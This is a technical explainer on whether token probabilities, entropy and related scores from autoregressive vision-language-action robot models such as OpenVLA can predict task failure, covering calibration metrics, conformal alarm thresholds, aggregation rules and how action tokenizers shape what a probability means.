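# Token entropy and predictive uncertainty as failure signals in autoregressive vision-language-action robot models

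## How a vision-language-action model chooses an action, and how failure signals are judged

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a program that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction such as "put eggplant into pot". *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines a VLA as a model that generates actions from visual and linguistic input and builds on at least one large pretrained vision or language model. Developers usually take a network trained on images and text from the internet and train it further on recordings of people operating robots. Roboticists call any such mapping from observations to movements a policy.

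A language model writes text by assigning a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, choosing one, and repeating the process. An autoregressive VLA chooses movements the same way, except that its tokens stand for small ranges of motion, so it produces probabilities for every movement without extra computation. Researchers already used token probabilities as a rough guide to whether a language model's answer is correct. Since 2025, several groups have studied whether these probabilities can also predict that a robot is about to fail, and whether other signals work better, such as disagreement among several versions of the policy or the policy's own verbal estimate of its chances.

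*SAFE* (2025), a paper on a failure detector of the same name, reports that current VLAs succeed 80 to 90% of the time on tasks from their training and 30 to 60% of the time on new tasks without further training. A timely alarm could let a robot that is about to fail stop, back up or ask a person for help. However, most of the evidence on failure signals comes from simulators. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, limit their findings to fine-tuned, token-based VLAs in simulation, and the same limit applies to much of the work on this subject.

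### One control step of OpenVLA

Both of those studies test OpenVLA, an open-source model with seven billion parameters. At each step, the model takes one camera image of 224 by 224 pixels and the instruction, according to *OpenVLA* (2024), the paper that introduced it. Two vision encoders turn the image into a grid of numerical vectors, and a small projector network converts these into the input format of the language model Llama 2, which receives them together with the instruction. The model uses no earlier images; its history length is one, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) notes.

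The model outputs a command with seven components, or action dimensions: three translations of the gripper, three rotations, and its opening or closing. OpenVLA's developers divided the range of each dimension into 256 equal bins and gave each bin a token, overwriting the 256 least-used entries of Llama's vocabulary. Each range runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, so that a few extreme movements do not widen the bins. If these percentiles for one translation were, for example, −20 mm and +20 mm, each bin would be about 0.16 mm wide, and bin 200 would represent a movement of roughly 11 mm.

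For each dimension the network computes a raw score $z_k$, called a logit, for every candidate bin $k$, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The policy takes the bin with the highest probability, appends its token to the input, and moves on to the next dimension. The seven distributions therefore arrive one after another, and each depends on the choices before it. With $o$ for the image and instruction and $q_i$ for the $i$-th token, the probability of a whole command is a product:

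$$p(q_1,\dots,q_7\mid o)=\prod_{i=1}^{7}p(q_i\mid q_1,\dots,q_{i-1},o)$$

The software converts the seven chosen bins back into numbers, the robot moves accordingly, the camera takes a new picture, and the loop repeats. OpenVLA completes about six such steps per second on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. An attempt of 100 steps produces 700 probability distributions, which have to be condensed to get a single warning signal.

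### What a token probability refers to

OpenVLA learned from 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations. Training minimized the cross-entropy between the network's distributions and the bins in the recordings. For a single command, with $q_i^{*}$ for the bin that the demonstration contains, the loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{7}\log p(q_i^{*}\mid q_1^{*},\dots,q_{i-1}^{*},o)$$

The loss falls as the network gives more probability to what the demonstrator did. If demonstrators in a thousand nearly identical situations chose one bin 600 times and another 400 times, the network minimizes its loss by giving those bins probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A token's probability therefore estimates how often a demonstrator would have made that small movement in that situation.

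The formula does not include task success. The fine-tuning data may not contain any failures either. For example, OpenVLA's developers replayed all 2,000 demonstrations from the simulated benchmark LIBERO and removed the 307 that did not complete the task before fine-tuning the model.

The same paper describes a case where a model's most likely action was often not useful. Every demonstration in BridgeData V2, a widely used dataset, began with a recorded action of all zeros, meaning no movement. RT-2-X, an earlier closed VLA with 55 billion parameters, was trained on the unfiltered data, and it often output zeros and froze. The evaluators got much better results by always executing its second most likely action.

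Zollo and Zemel nevertheless give a reason to expect some connection between token probabilities and success. In a familiar situation, a policy tends to give its chosen action high probability and to succeed, while low probability can reflect an ambiguous scene or one unlike the training data. They treat the link as a hypothesis to test because the training objective does not enforce it.

### Policies without token probabilities

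Many newer robot models have no token entropy because they don't compute a softmax over candidate action bins. A diffusion or flow-matching policy starts from random noise and refines it over several passes into an action chunk, a short series of consecutive movements expressed as continuous values. Other models regress the action in one pass. For example, *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a variant of OpenVLA in which a small network that outputs continuous values replaces the token layer.

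Speed explains much of the shift away from decoding actions as tokens. In *FAST* (2025), a policy that decoded 30 to 60 tokens for each one-second chunk of actions took about 750 milliseconds per chunk, while its diffusion counterpart took about 100. The token version trained with much less compute, however, and followed instructions more closely. Developers have since combined the two approaches, as in *$\pi_{0.5}$* (2025), where the model trains on tokens and acts by flow matching. Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) also attach a flow-matching component to a token-based backbone in *MolmoAct2*. Its predecessor MolmoAct, one of the four models in Zollo and Zemel's study, acted through tokens. In *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe this token co-training as one of the two prevailing uses of action tokens. The other is in autoregressive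 policies, which decode the tokens into movement.

In a co-trained model, the language backbone can still compute token probabilities, but the robot executes a different, continuous action. The entropy of those tokens would therefore describe a movement the robot never makes. Research on autoregressive control continues in 2026, including work on tokenizers such as *TOAST* (2026), but autoregressive models are one family among several. *ActionCache* (2026) describes flow-based models as a prominent class of recent VLAs.

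### Rollouts, LIBERO and alarms

To test whether a signal predicts failure, researchers have the policy attempt a task many times. Each attempt, called a rollout or episode, gets a single label of success or failure for the whole attempt. Usually nobody marks when a failed attempt went wrong.

Most of these rollouts take place in LIBERO. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built the benchmark of 130 simulated household-style tasks to study robots that learn one task after another. They wrote each goal as a set of logical conditions, for instance that one object is on another, and the simulation ends once all the conditions hold. That makes labels cheap and unambiguous. They also supplied 50 human demonstrations for every task. VLA researchers mostly use four suites of ten tasks:

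- Spatial: the robot puts a bowl on a plate, and has to pick the right one of two identical bowls by its location.
- Object: the robot picks up and places a different object in each task.
- Goal: objects and layout stay fixed while the instruction changes.
- LIBERO-10, also called LIBERO-Long: longer tasks with varied objects and layouts.

OpenVLA's developers fine-tuned a separate copy for each suite and tested it on the same ten tasks it was trained on, with 500 rollouts per suite in each of three runs. Average success was 84.7% on Spatial, 88.4% on Object, 79.2% on Goal and 53.7% on LIBERO-10. A run of 500 thus yields about 58 failures to study on Object and about 230 on LIBERO-10. Zollo and Zemel chose LIBERO because it was, to their knowledge, the only benchmark with a wide range of publicly released fine-tuned models, and because enough real-robot trials would have cost too much. Because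 each policy was trained on the test tasks in the same simulator, any relation it shows between probability and success may not carry over to a real kitchen.

A failure score is any number that should be higher when the rollout is more likely to fail. An operator needs a threshold to turn the score into an alarm. In *SAFE*, the detector computes a score $s_t$ at each time step from the rollout so far and raises a flag when the score exceeds a threshold $\delta_t$.

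Conformal prediction is a way to set the threshold with a known false-alarm rate. In its simplest form, developers collect, say, 99 successful rollouts not used for training, record the highest score in each, and set the threshold at the 90th value in ascending order. If a new successful rollout comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking, so it exceeds the threshold at most 10% of the time. *SAFE* uses a version in which the threshold varies over time and equals the average score $\mu_t$ of successful rollouts plus a margin $h_t$. A new successful rollout stays below this threshold throughout with probability $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate the operator has chosen.

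The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means roughly that the new rollouts resemble the calibration rollouts. A new task or a moved camera can break this assumption, and *SAFE*'s test on held-out tasks uses a limit set on other tasks. The guarantee also does not ensure that the alarm catches any failures. With $\alpha$ at 10%, a score that is pure noise would flag, on average, 8 of 80 successful rollouts and 2 of 20 failed ones. The false-alarm rate would be the guaranteed 10%, but four in five alarms would be wrong. *SAFE* describes a score that leaves the band as a failure declared with "nominal confidence $1-\alpha$", which suggests a stronger claim than the mathematics supports.

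### Calibration and discrimination

Let $c$ be a policy's confidence in a rollout and $y$ the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The policy is calibrated if, among all rollouts with confidence $c$, the share with $y = 1$ is $c$. A policy that outputs 80% before every attempt and succeeds in 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for detecting failures because it never changes. Detecting failures requires discrimination, which means that confidence tends to be lower for failures than for successes.

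In the opposite case, a second policy outputs 0.99 before each success and 0.98 before each failure. Its confidence is far too high before failures, but a threshold between the two values would catch every failure. The table compares both policies with a third, which outputs 0.95 before 80 rollouts, of which 76 succeed, and 0.20 before 20 rollouts, of which 4 succeed. All three policies are invented, and each succeeds in 80 of 100 rollouts.

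| Confidence before the rollout | ECE | Brier score | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.80 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 for successes, 0.98 for failures | 0.204 | 0.192 | 0.790 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 or 0.20, correct on average | 0 | 0.070 | 0.259 | 0.875 |

The perfect detector in the second row scores worst of the three on the first three measures, where lower is better, but it is also the easiest to repair. Rescaling cannot add information to a constant score, but a rescaling function fitted on a few labelled rollouts could move the second detector's scores of 0.98 and 0.99 towards 0 and 1 without changing their order.

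Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and success. Because a single rollout has no success rate, the usual estimate sorts $N$ rollouts by confidence, cuts them into $M$ groups $B_m$ and compares the mean confidence in each group with its share of successes:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

As the first row shows, ECE does not measure discrimination. It is also noisy at the sample sizes common in robotics. Zollo and Zemel divide 500 rollouts into 12 groups of about 42. With a true success rate near 80%, the observed rate in each group varies by about six percentage points, so even a perfectly calibrated policy would show an ECE of around 0.05 when estimated this way.

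The Brier score avoids grouping. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. It rewards calibration and informative variation together, so a single score does not show which of the two is lacking. It also depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. A constant forecast equal to the success rate $p$ scores $p(1-p)$, which is 0.10 on Object and 0.25 on LIBERO-10 at OpenVLA's success rates. Brier scores from different suites are therefore not comparable without this baseline.

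Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is a proper scoring rule too, with a harsher penalty for confident errors:

$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i\log c_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-c_i)\bigr]$$

A failure at confidence 0.999 adds 0.998 to the Brier sum and 6.9 to the negative log-likelihood (NLL) sum, where it counts as much as about thirty successes at confidence 0.8. This heavy penalty suits settings where confident failures cause the damage, but it means a handful of rollouts can dominate the average. Like the Brier score, NLL depends on task difficulty.

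The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counted as half. If $F$ is the set of $n_F$ failures and $S$ the set of $n_S$ successes,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_F\,n_S}\sum_{i\in F}\sum_{j\in S}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[s_i=s_j]\Bigr)$$

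An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation; some papers multiply the value by 100. Any confidence $c$ can be converted to a failure score by taking $1-c$. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it does not show where to set the threshold, how many alarms will be false when failures are rare, or whether the score rose before or after the failure.

With 58 failures among 500 rollouts, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a standard error of about 0.04 around 0.5, so a reported 0.55 on the Object suite is weak evidence that the score predicts failure. Pooling ten tasks can also inflate AUROC. If one task nearly always fails and a score is higher on that task but otherwise uninformative, its AUROC over the whole suite will be well above 0.5, even though it does not separate failures from successes within any task.

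## Turning token probabilities into one uncertainty score

OpenVLA produces seven token distributions for each command. Researchers reduce each distribution to a score for its token, then combine the seven scores into one for the action. They borrowed most of these scores from work on language models and classifiers. Pooling the action scores over a whole rollout is a separate problem.

### Scores for a single token

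The simplest score uses only the selected-token probability $p$:

$$u=-\ln p$$

The negative logarithm of the chosen token's probability $p$ is 0 when the model is certain and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0. A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (Valle, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses one minus the highest probability in the distribution. Both scores rank single tokens in the same order if the policy always picks the most likely bin, as OpenVLA does, but the rankings can differ if the policy samples its tokens at random. For example, if one bin has probability 0.9 but the policy samples another whose probability is 0.02, the negative logarithm is 3.9, a strong warning, while one minus the highest probability is only 0.1.

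Neither score depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. Valle and colleagues also adapt three scores that do. The Prediction Confidence Score is the margin between the two likeliest bins, and a small margin means high uncertainty:

$$m=p_{(1)}-p_{(2)}$$

DeepGini comes from research on testing neural networks. It equals the chance that two independent draws from the distribution land in different bins:

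$$g=1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

Entropy is the average of $-\ln p_k$ over the whole distribution:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

Token entropy runs from 0, when one bin has all the probability, to $\ln 256\approx 5.55$ nats, when all 256 bins are equally likely. The table shows the scores for three invented distributions.

| Distribution over bins | $-\ln p$ | Margin | DeepGini | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
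| Two rivals: 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.598 | 0.10 | 0.495 | 0.688 |
| Short tail: 0.55, and nine bins at 0.05 | 0.598 | 0.50 | 0.675 | 1.677 |
| Long tail: 0.72, and 28 bins at 0.01 | 0.329 | 0.71 | 0.479 | 1.526 |

The negative logarithm is the same for the two rivals and the short tail because the selected bin has the same probability in both. The two rivals are the most uncertain case by the margin, since a slight change in the image could flip the choice, but the least uncertain by entropy, because only two movements are possible. DeepGini and entropy also differ on the long tail. DeepGini squares each probability, so the 28 bins with a probability of 0.01 barely affect it, but they account for most of the entropy.

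None of these scores accounts for the distance between bins. Every number in that row would be the same whether the two competing bins were neighbours a fraction of a millimetre apart or one was a move to the left and the other a move to the right.

Valle and colleagues' results suggest that the choice among these scores hardly matters for OpenVLA. They ran three models in the simulator SimplerEnv, and experts graded 908 successful attempts as high, medium or low quality. They averaged each score over an attempt and computed its rank correlation with the grade, where a positive value means that lower uncertainty went with better execution. For OpenVLA's 32 successful attempts at picking up an object, the correlations were 0.435 for the highest probability, 0.435 for the margin, 0.457 for DeepGini and 0.443 for entropy. They may be so similar because the model often splits nearly all the probability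 between two bins. When two bins share all of it, the four scores depend only on the larger of the two probabilities and rank tokens identically.

For $\pi_0$, a flow-matching policy, the two scores correlated in opposite directions on the same attempts to stack one object on another, at −0.657 for the highest probability and +0.373 for entropy. Valle and colleagues had to take $\pi_0$'s probabilities from a discrete representation that precedes the flow-matching stage, so the result is weak evidence about autoregressive models. Still, a score that works on one model may need fresh validation on another.

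All four scores take little compute. Valle and colleagues found that extracting the probabilities and computing the scores took about 13 milliseconds on OpenVLA, on top of 363 milliseconds for inference. On SpatialVLA, the third model in their study, the scores added 153 milliseconds to an inference time of 751 milliseconds.

### Combining the tokens of one action

Let $p_1,\dots,p_D$ be the selected-token probabilities of one action, with $D=7$ for OpenVLA. The usual candidates for a single confidence value are the smallest and the largest of them, and the arithmetic mean $A$, geometric mean $G$ and joint probability $J$:

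$$A=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}p_i,\qquad G=\Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{D}p_i\Bigr)^{1/D},\qquad J=\prod_{i=1}^{D}p_i$$

In an example command, A, the translation tokens have probabilities 0.62, 0.55 and 0.90, the rotation tokens 0.97, 0.95 and 0.93, and the gripper token 0.999. These sum to 5.919, so their arithmetic mean is 0.846. Their product is 0.263, and its seventh root, the geometric mean, is 0.826. The table compares A with command B, which has six tokens with probability 0.96 and one with probability 0.159.

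| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Maximum | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 0.846 | 0.826 | 0.55 | 0.999 | 0.263 |
| Command B | 0.846 | 0.743 | 0.159 | 0.96 | 0.124 |

The arithmetic mean is identical, although B contains a token to which the model assigned a low probability. The geometric mean drops by a tenth and the minimum by almost three quarters. How heavily that token should count depends on what it controls. For a wrist rotation where several adjacent bins would all work, a probability of 0.159 may be harmless.

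Perplexity, a common measure of how well a language model predicts a text, is the geometric mean turned upside down:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\ln p_i\Bigr)=\frac{1}{G}$$

Command A has a perplexity of 1.21 and command B one of 1.35. If every token had probability 0.5, the perplexity would be 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely options each time. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) prints the formula with $\exp$ outside and a base-2 logarithm inside. This mixed formula would give 2.72 for the sequence with probabilities of 0.5, and 1.32 for command A. Its result is the correct perplexity raised to the power 1.44, so it ranks actions in the same order but can no longer be read as a number of equally likely options. The slip does not affect the paper's failure predictor, which uses each token's entropy and negative log-probability,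 along with two estimates based on the Dirichlet distribution, instead of perplexity.

Papers use similar names for different rules. *SAFE* tests a baseline called "max prob.", defined as the largest value of $-\ln p_i$ among an action's tokens. The largest negative logarithm belongs to the least likely token, so this baseline corresponds to the minimum in the table, whereas Zollo and Zemel use "Max" for the highest probability. *SAFE*'s "avg prob." is the mean of $-\ln p_i$, so it ranks actions exactly as the geometric mean and perplexity do. *SAFE* also computes the mean and maximum of the tokens' entropies. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) computes negative log-probabilities and entropies for each action dimension as baselines for a learned method.

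The joint probability is the only rule with an exact meaning in the model, since it estimates how often a demonstrator would have produced precisely this sequence of bins. But it is usually far too low as an estimate of task success, because a robot can miss the demonstrator's exact bin in several dimensions and still pick up a bowl.

The product of token probabilities also shrinks as the action gets longer. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), a study of language-model agents, found that multiplying token probabilities gave "nearly useless estimates", because harder tasks led to longer actions and the product stayed near zero. OpenVLA avoids this problem by always emitting seven tokens, so the product and the geometric mean rank its actions identically. The problem remains for the autoregressive model $\pi_0$-FAST, whose tokenizer uses a variable number of tokens for a chunk of fixed duration.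 If every token had probability 0.95, the product would be 0.21 for a chunk of 30 tokens and 0.05 for one of 60, while the geometric mean would be 0.95 for both.

### The comparison across four models

Zollo and Zemel compared four of these rules on OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA, using the token probabilities of the first action, before the robot had moved. UniVLA emits four tokens per step from a codebook of 16 and decodes them together into a movement. NORA emits a sequence of tokens for a whole action chunk. Each cell below gives the ECE and then the Brier score, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. Lower is better for both. The last column is the mean failure rate, calculated from the study's success rates.

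| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Maximum | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.170 / 0.216 | 0.160 / 0.211 | 0.220 / 0.239 | 0.251 / 0.251 | 0.251 |
| MolmoAct | 0.116 / 0.137 | 0.113 / 0.136 | 0.083 / 0.128 | 0.147 / 0.147 | 0.147 |
| UniVLA | 0.123 / 0.069 | 0.144 / 0.078 | 0.336 / 0.192 | 0.049 / 0.046 | 0.044 |
| NORA | 0.140 / 0.142 | 0.162 / 0.150 | 0.442 / 0.354 | 0.148 / 0.148 | 0.148 |
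| All four | 0.137 / 0.141 | 0.145 / 0.144 | 0.270 / 0.228 | 0.148 / 0.148 | 0.147 |

For OpenVLA, the maximum has an ECE and a Brier score of 0.251, both equal to the failure rate. A confidence fixed at 1 would produce the same values. Each success would add 0 to the Brier score's sum and each failure 1, so the average would be the failure rate. The ECE would be the gap between 1 and the success rate, which is also the failure rate.

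OpenVLA's NLL is 3.446, or about 13.8 per failure, which corresponds to a maximum roughly one millionth below 1. The maximum varies so little that it can hardly help anyone decide which rollout to stop.

A near-certain gripper token is the likely cause. At the start of a rollout, the gripper is normally open and should stay open while the arm approaches the object, so its command is easy to predict. Zollo and Zemel's experiment with 20 rewordings of each instruction is consistent with this explanation. OpenVLA's first gripper command matched the one for the original instruction in more than 99% of cases in all three suites tested, whereas the six motion components matched exactly only 50 to 65% of the time on average. Agreement on the gripper command does not prove that its probability was near 1.

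However, the gripper cannot be the whole explanation, because the maximum is just as saturated for the other models, whose NLL divided by failure rate is between 13.4 and 13.7. Neither UniVLA nor NORA has a separate gripper token. The maximum comes out near 1 whenever the model gives even one token in an action a probability near 1.

That also explains why the maximum has the lowest ECE and Brier score for UniVLA. UniVLA succeeds in about 96% of its rollouts, so a confidence that stays near 1 is close to the average success rate. The maximum has the worst NLL of the four rules (0.589, against 0.276 for the arithmetic mean) because NLL penalizes confident failures.

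For MolmoAct, the minimum has the lowest error on every measure. The minimum is never above the geometric mean, the geometric mean is never above the arithmetic mean, and the arithmetic mean is never above the maximum, so going from the maximum to the minimum lowers the reported confidence. This steadily reduces MolmoAct's ECE and steadily increases UniVLA's, while OpenVLA and NORA have their lowest ECE with one of the two means. MolmoAct's average token probability appears too high for its success rate, and UniVLA's appears too low.

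The comparison therefore mostly shows which rule puts confidence at the right level for a given model, which rescaling could do for any of them. It includes no AUROC, so it does not settle which rule most reliably ranks failures above successes. The Brier scores are not encouraging on this point either. A constant forecast equal to each suite's success rate would score 0.170 for OpenVLA, 0.122 for MolmoAct, 0.042 for UniVLA and 0.115 for NORA, better than every rule in the table. That forecast uses the test results themselves, so it is a harsh standard for an unadjusted score, but an informative score with the right scale would beat it.

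Zollo and Zemel chose the arithmetic mean, which has the lowest average error of the four. It is only slightly better than the geometric mean (0.137 vs. 0.145 in ECE and 0.522 vs. 0.525 in NLL), and the geometric mean does better for two of the four models. They suggest that the geometric mean does slightly worse on average because a single improbable token does not necessarily mean the task is at risk.

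*Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents* (2024) found a similar dependence on the setting. Its language-model agents sampled several candidate answers and used the one with the highest score. Scoring by the mean token probability gave the highest success rate on command-line tasks (24%, against 18% for the minimum) and on text-based household tasks. On a simulated shopping site, where the score covered a whole series of steps, the minimum was best, at 33% against 30% for the mean. These figures come from a single random seed, so the small differences are weak evidence.

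### Equal weights for unequal dimensions

The arithmetic mean gives OpenVLA's seven action dimensions equal weight, which is hard to defend on physical grounds. If the gripper's probability in command A fell from 0.999 to 0.5 just as the fingers should close, the mean would drop from 0.846 to 0.774. An equal fall in the probability of a wrist rotation would lower the mean by the same amount, although uncertainty about closing the gripper seems more likely to make the robot lose the object. While the gripper token's probability stays near 1, it raises every confidence value a little without distorting the ranking of actions.

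Zollo and Zemel also treated each dimension's probability as a separate confidence and found that ECE differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions. This supports recalibrating each dimension on its own, but it does not show that the dimensions need different weights, because ECE does not measure discrimination.

Valle and colleagues provide some evidence that the importance of a dimension depends on the task. They measured how abruptly successive commands changed, separately for position and orientation. When the task was picking up objects, the orientation measure correlated more strongly with the experts' grades for all three models. When SpatialVLA placed one object inside another, the position measure correlated more strongly (0.502 against 0.380). Both measures are computed from the commands, not the token probabilities, so they are only indirect evidence for weighting the dimensions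 unequally.

Equal weights require no labelled rollouts, while learned weights need enough failures to show which dimensions matter. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) learns weights on LIBERO to emphasize the axes most critical to the motion. Weights learned on one suite may not suit another, since Zollo and Zemel found no dimension that was consistently the best or worst calibrated across models and suites.

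Weighting by dimension also requires tokens that correspond to dimensions. MolmoAct can use several tokens for one dimension, so Zollo and Zemel average within each dimension before averaging across dimensions, to keep those with more tokens from counting more. In UniVLA and NORA, each token can affect several components of the movement at once, so token uncertainties can't be weighted by dimension.

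## How the action tokenizer changes what a probability means

The action tokenizer, the code that translates movements into tokens and back, determines whether a token belongs to a single action dimension and what its probability refers to. In OpenVLA, a probability of 0.9 refers to one component of the command falling within one narrow range, whereas in UniVLA it refers to one possible change in the camera image over the next second.

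| Model | What one token stands for | Tokens per prediction | Uncertainty per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2, OpenVLA | One bin of one dimension | One per dimension | Yes, given the earlier tokens |
| MolmoAct | A bin of one dimension, sometimes with several tokens per dimension | Varies | Yes, after averaging within the dimension |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, NORA | One or more rounded coefficients, often from different dimensions | Varies | No |
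| UniVLA | One of 16 learned codes | 4 | No |

### One bin of one dimension

RT-2, the 2023 model that introduced the VLA approach, uses one binned token per dimension, like OpenVLA. Let $\ell$ be the lower end of a dimension's range and $\Delta$ the bin width. In the version that Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, describe, token $k$ decodes to the centre of its bin:

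$$\hat a=\ell+\left(k-\tfrac12\right)\Delta$$

The entropy of each token therefore describes one dimension, but only given the tokens before it. Suppose the model considers it equally likely that the arm will pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and the first token settles which. That token has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and the other six may have almost none because they follow from the first. The average over the seven tokens is then only about 0.10 nats. If the model predicted the tokens in a different order, the uncertainty would appear under a different dimension. Liu and colleagues point out in their work on ordered action tokens that the order is a manual choice.

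When a tokenizer bins a whole chunk of smooth movement at a high control rate, each value is nearly the same as the last, so a model can predict most tokens by copying. *FAST* demonstrated this with a small transformer that had to draw a curve through four points. As the number of samples per curve rose from 25 to 800, the error grew steeply, until the model repeated its first value. Copied tokens can have high probabilities even when the movement as a whole is wrong, so average confidence could rise with the control rate without any improvement in the policy.

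MolmoAct also uses 256 bins per dimension. *MolmoAct Action Reasoning Models that can Reason in Space* (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes an action as one symbol per dimension, while Zollo and Zemel found several tokens per dimension and encodings of variable length. Both could be right if the model writes some symbols as more than one token. Either way, each token belongs to a known dimension.

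MolmoAct first generates a coarse depth map of the scene as a string of tokens, then a planned path of up to five points in the image, and then the action tokens, which depend on both. If two paths are similarly probable, the path tokens reflect that uncertainty. Once the model has chosen a path, the action tokens can have probabilities near 1. A confidence score computed from action tokens alone, like Zollo and Zemel's, leaves out the uncertainty about the path.

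### Compressed chunks

The FAST tokenizer, which $\pi_0$-FAST uses, compresses a chunk in five steps:

1. It rescales each dimension so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data become −1 and 1.
2. It applies the discrete cosine transform to each dimension. The transform rewrites a series of values over time as a sum of cosine waves, with one coefficient per frequency.
3. It multiplies the coefficients by a scale factor, usually 10, and rounds them to whole numbers. Most become zero.
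4. It lines up the numbers with the lowest frequency of every dimension first, then the next frequency, and so on.
5. It merges frequent runs of numbers into single tokens with byte-pair encoding, a method that language models use to build words from letters.

A single token can therefore affect the whole chunk. With the standard form of the transform and a chunk of 16 time steps, raising the lowest coefficient by one rounding step shifts all 16 values by 0.025 on the scale from −1 to 1. Raising the next coefficient by one rounding step tilts the chunk, adding about 0.035 to the first value and subtracting the same amount from the last.

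The merging step prevents token probabilities from being read dimension by dimension. The order in step 4 usually puts numbers from different dimensions next to each other, so one token may encode both the average forward movement and the average sideways movement. If that token has a probability of 0.6, the uncertainty could be about either movement or both. Adding up the probabilities of all tokens that begin with the same number would recover the distribution of that first number, but the rest of the token would still be encoded jointly with it.

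*TOAST* instead groups all the coefficients of one dimension together. Most of its tokens should then fall within a single dimension, which would allow a rough estimate per dimension.

NORA uses FAST+, a version of the tokenizer with 2,048 tokens, trained on a million action sequences from many robots. *NORA* (Hung, Sun et al., 2025) describes a base model that predicts one action at a time and a variant, NORA-Long, that predicts five. The cosine transform changes nothing for a single time step, so the base model's tokens are merged groups of rounded values. With the usual scale factor of 10, each dimension would have about 21 levels between −1 and 1, compared with OpenVLA's 256. Zollo and Zemel probably tested NORA-Long, since they describe a model that predicts chunks, and the 85% average success rate they report is closest to the 88% that Hung and colleagues report for NORA-Long.

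### Learned codes

*UniVLA* (2025) describes a network that compares video frames and compresses the difference between them into a few entries from a codebook, a fixed list of learned vectors. According to Zhong and colleagues, the frames are one second apart. The policy predicts these entries as tokens, and a small additional network, the action head, turns them into robot commands.

Each prediction has four tokens with 16 possible values each, so there are $16^4=65{,}536$ combinations, and the entropy of one token can't exceed $\ln 16=2.77$ nats. No token gives an uncertainty for the gripper or the wrist alone. The action head can also introduce errors that the token probabilities may not reflect, such as placing the fingers five millimetres too far to the left.

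Code numbers have no natural order either. *Beyond Reconstruction* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied 22 learned tokenizers and distinguished two kinds of wrong prediction. A benign mismatch is a token sequence that differs from the demonstrated one but encodes a similar action. An uncontrolled mismatch can cause an arbitrarily large error in the movement, because the usual training objectives for tokenizers and policies do not limit that error. In the paper's rollouts, policies often produced sequences that never occurred in the demonstrations, and some of these still decoded to valid actions.

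### Entropy ignores the distance between bins

Because entropy does not depend on the distance between bins, it can rate a harmless distribution as more uncertain than a risky one. The table uses the translation from the earlier example, with bins about 0.16 mm wide:

| Distribution | Highest probability | Entropy (nats) | Standard deviation of the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four neighbouring bins at 0.25 each | 0.25 | $\ln 4=1.39$ | 0.17 mm |
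| Two bins at 0.5 each, at −10.5 mm and +10.5 mm | 0.50 | $\ln 2=0.69$ | 10.5 mm |

In the first case, any choice moves the gripper to practically the same place. In the second, the model may be split between two incompatible movements. Yet entropy is twice as high in the first case and the highest probability is lower, so both measures give the wrong ranking.

The standard deviation in the last column ranks them correctly. For binned actions it takes hardly any extra computation, because the model already outputs the probability of every bin and the bin centres $x_k$ are known:

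$$\sigma^2=\sum_k p_k\,(x_k-\bar x)^2,\qquad \bar x=\sum_k p_k x_k$$

Published methods get a similar effect from the actions themselves. *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses ordinary entropy for discrete controls such as the gripper. For $d$ continuous dimensions, it uses the entropy of a normal distribution with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the actions:

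$$E=\tfrac12\ln\bigl[(2\pi e)^d\det\Sigma\bigr]$$

With one dimension measured in millimetres, this gives −0.33 for the four neighbouring bins and 3.77 for the two distant ones. The formula fails when one dimension does not vary, because the determinant is then zero and the score falls to minus infinity, however much the other dimensions vary. The formula also cannot distinguish two separate clusters from one broad spread with the same covariance.

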